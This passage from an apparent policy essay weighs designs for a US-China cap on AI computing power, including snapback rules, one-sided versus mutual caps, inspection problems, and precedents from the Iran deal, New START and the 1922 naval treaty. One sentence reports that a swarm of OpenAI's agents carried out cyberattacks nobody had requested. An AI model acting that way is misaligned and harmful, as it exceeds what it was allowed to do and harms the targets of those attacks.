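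**Legislation.** Congress could write the relief into law, which would help most by changing the default. A president ended Iran's relief by declining to renew it, but a statute could keep the licences available for as long as inspectors certified compliance with the cap, and require a vote to stop them. A later Congress could repeal the law, and the current political mood favours tighter export controls. The GAIN AI Act, a bill described in the Fudan paper, would stop companies exporting high-end chips until they had met American demand. A law like that could interrupt deliveries to China even if nobody in Washington meant to break the agreement.

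**Snapback for both sides.** Iran could not use the Security Council against the United States, and the Council would be useless in a dispute between the United States and China because both have vetoes. An automatic rule could replace it. If the United States owed licences for 60,000 chips in a quarter but issued them for only 20,000, China's ceiling would rise by 40,000 chips, which it could supply itself. If inspectors reported that China had exceeded its ceiling or refused a visit, American licences would stop until China corrected the breach.

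Iran could also cut back its commitments without leaving the deal, as it did from 2019, but the text did not say how far it could go, and the European governments rejected its argument that the deal allowed the cuts. An automatic rule would fix the size of China's response in advance, so Washington could not hold China to the cap while withholding the chips. But the remedy would depend on China's ability to make the missing chips, and someone would still have to decide whether a refused visit was a breach or a reasonable defence of military secrets. The rule also could not stop a president who was willing to lose the cap, as Trump was willing to lose Iran's limits in 2018.

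### The case for capping China alone

A compute cap on China alone would not require Washington to limit its own AI development, which it may never agree to do. Even Amodei, who wants to slow the field down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a halt would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants talks with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. A government that finds even this too cautious will not cap its own data centres.

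A one-sided deal would also be simple for the United States. The executive branch already issues the licences, and no foreign inspector would enter an American laboratory. The United States has refused such access before. Wasil and colleagues mention that it rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because inspectors might learn companies' secrets.

The United States is already prepared to sell H200s for a fee, without getting any limit on Chinese computing in return. It could ask for a cap in exchange for the sales. A cap might also make American restraint easier, because Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States can slow down only if China does too.

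This last point depends on what Washington does with the time. Capping China would remove a reason to slow down as well as a reason to hurry, and nothing in the deal would oblige American companies to use their lead to improve safety. The accidents that alarmed Amodei happened at the leading companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents carrying out cyberattacks that nobody had requested, which a cap on Chinese chips would not have prevented.

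Opponents of chip sales would reject offering China chips in return for a cap. FDD argued in December 2025 that selling the H200 to China would strengthen the Chinese armed forces and set a harmful precedent for later negotiations. It wanted the export-control agency to have more capacity to investigate violations instead. NIPP (2026), a US defence think-tank, rejects the whole approach because it considers AI a general-purpose capability that does not suit the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. That objection goes too far for chips, since inspectors can count them, but NIPP is right that a cap on chips would not limit talent or algorithms.

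Getting China to agree is still the greater obstacle. Beijing hardly wants the chips it would get in exchange, so a cap loose enough for it to accept would probably not slow China much.

### The case for capping both countries

Under a mutual cap, each country could respond to a breach by resuming the training it had given up. American companies could do so if China secretly trained a forbidden model, and China could do so if the United States left the agreement. Iran, by contrast, could respond to the loss of its oil sales only by enriching more uranium, which worried the Europeans more than it influenced Trump.

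New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, is a small example. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. In June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments still said they would stay within the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems. They had lost much of their ability to check each other's compliance, but neither wanted to start building while the other held back.

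In Gan's model, a threat to resume can be credible because a country that discovers cheating early enough would restart its own development if recovering its position was worth the added cost and danger. A promise backed by that threat depends less on goodwill than the one Iran received in 2015. The Center for American Progress, a US think-tank, likewise argues that a joint slowdown requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. But in the same model, if each country expects the other to race, racing is the sensible choice for both, so an agreement that breaks down may not be restored.

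A mutual cap would fit China's claim to equal rights, but the parties would have to decide what equality meant. In Rhodium Group's looser scenario, the United States has seven times as much computing power as China in 2027. A common ceiling at China's level would require the United States to switch off six-sevenths of its computing power. Ceilings proportional to each country's existing computing power would keep China in second place.

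Both problems have precedents. In July 2020 China refused to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals were far larger. Its chief arms-control official said that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it three large warships for every five that the United States or Britain could have. Japanese nationalists resented the limit, and in 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

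The two governments might avoid this problem by limiting the size of a training run instead of the number of chips. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would apply to both countries, so China could call the deal equal, and the United States would keep its larger data centres. But with seven times as many chips, the United States could finish a forbidden run in a seventh of the time. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to demand closer inspection of American sites than the Americans demanded of Chinese ones.

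The main objection is still that the United States would be reluctant to hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that holding back would benefit the United States, because a rival that feared American AI might start a preventive war, and such a war with a near-equal power would be extremely destructive. NIPP reaches the opposite conclusion because it thinks China, as the weaker power, gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up. They could both be partly right, because a country that is behind gains more from a pause if it keeps working in secret.

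Goldstein and Salib would overcome Chinese reluctance by threatening to throttle trade unless Beijing joins a mutual deal. This resembles the pressure on Iran before 2013, except that China can retaliate. The plan would also have to overcome a problem that the Iran deal exposed, which is that a government can easily reimpose a penalty after lifting it if the penalty was easy to impose in the first place.

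So far the United States and China have accepted common limits only where those limits required little of either side. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement didn't require either country to admit inspectors or give up chips.
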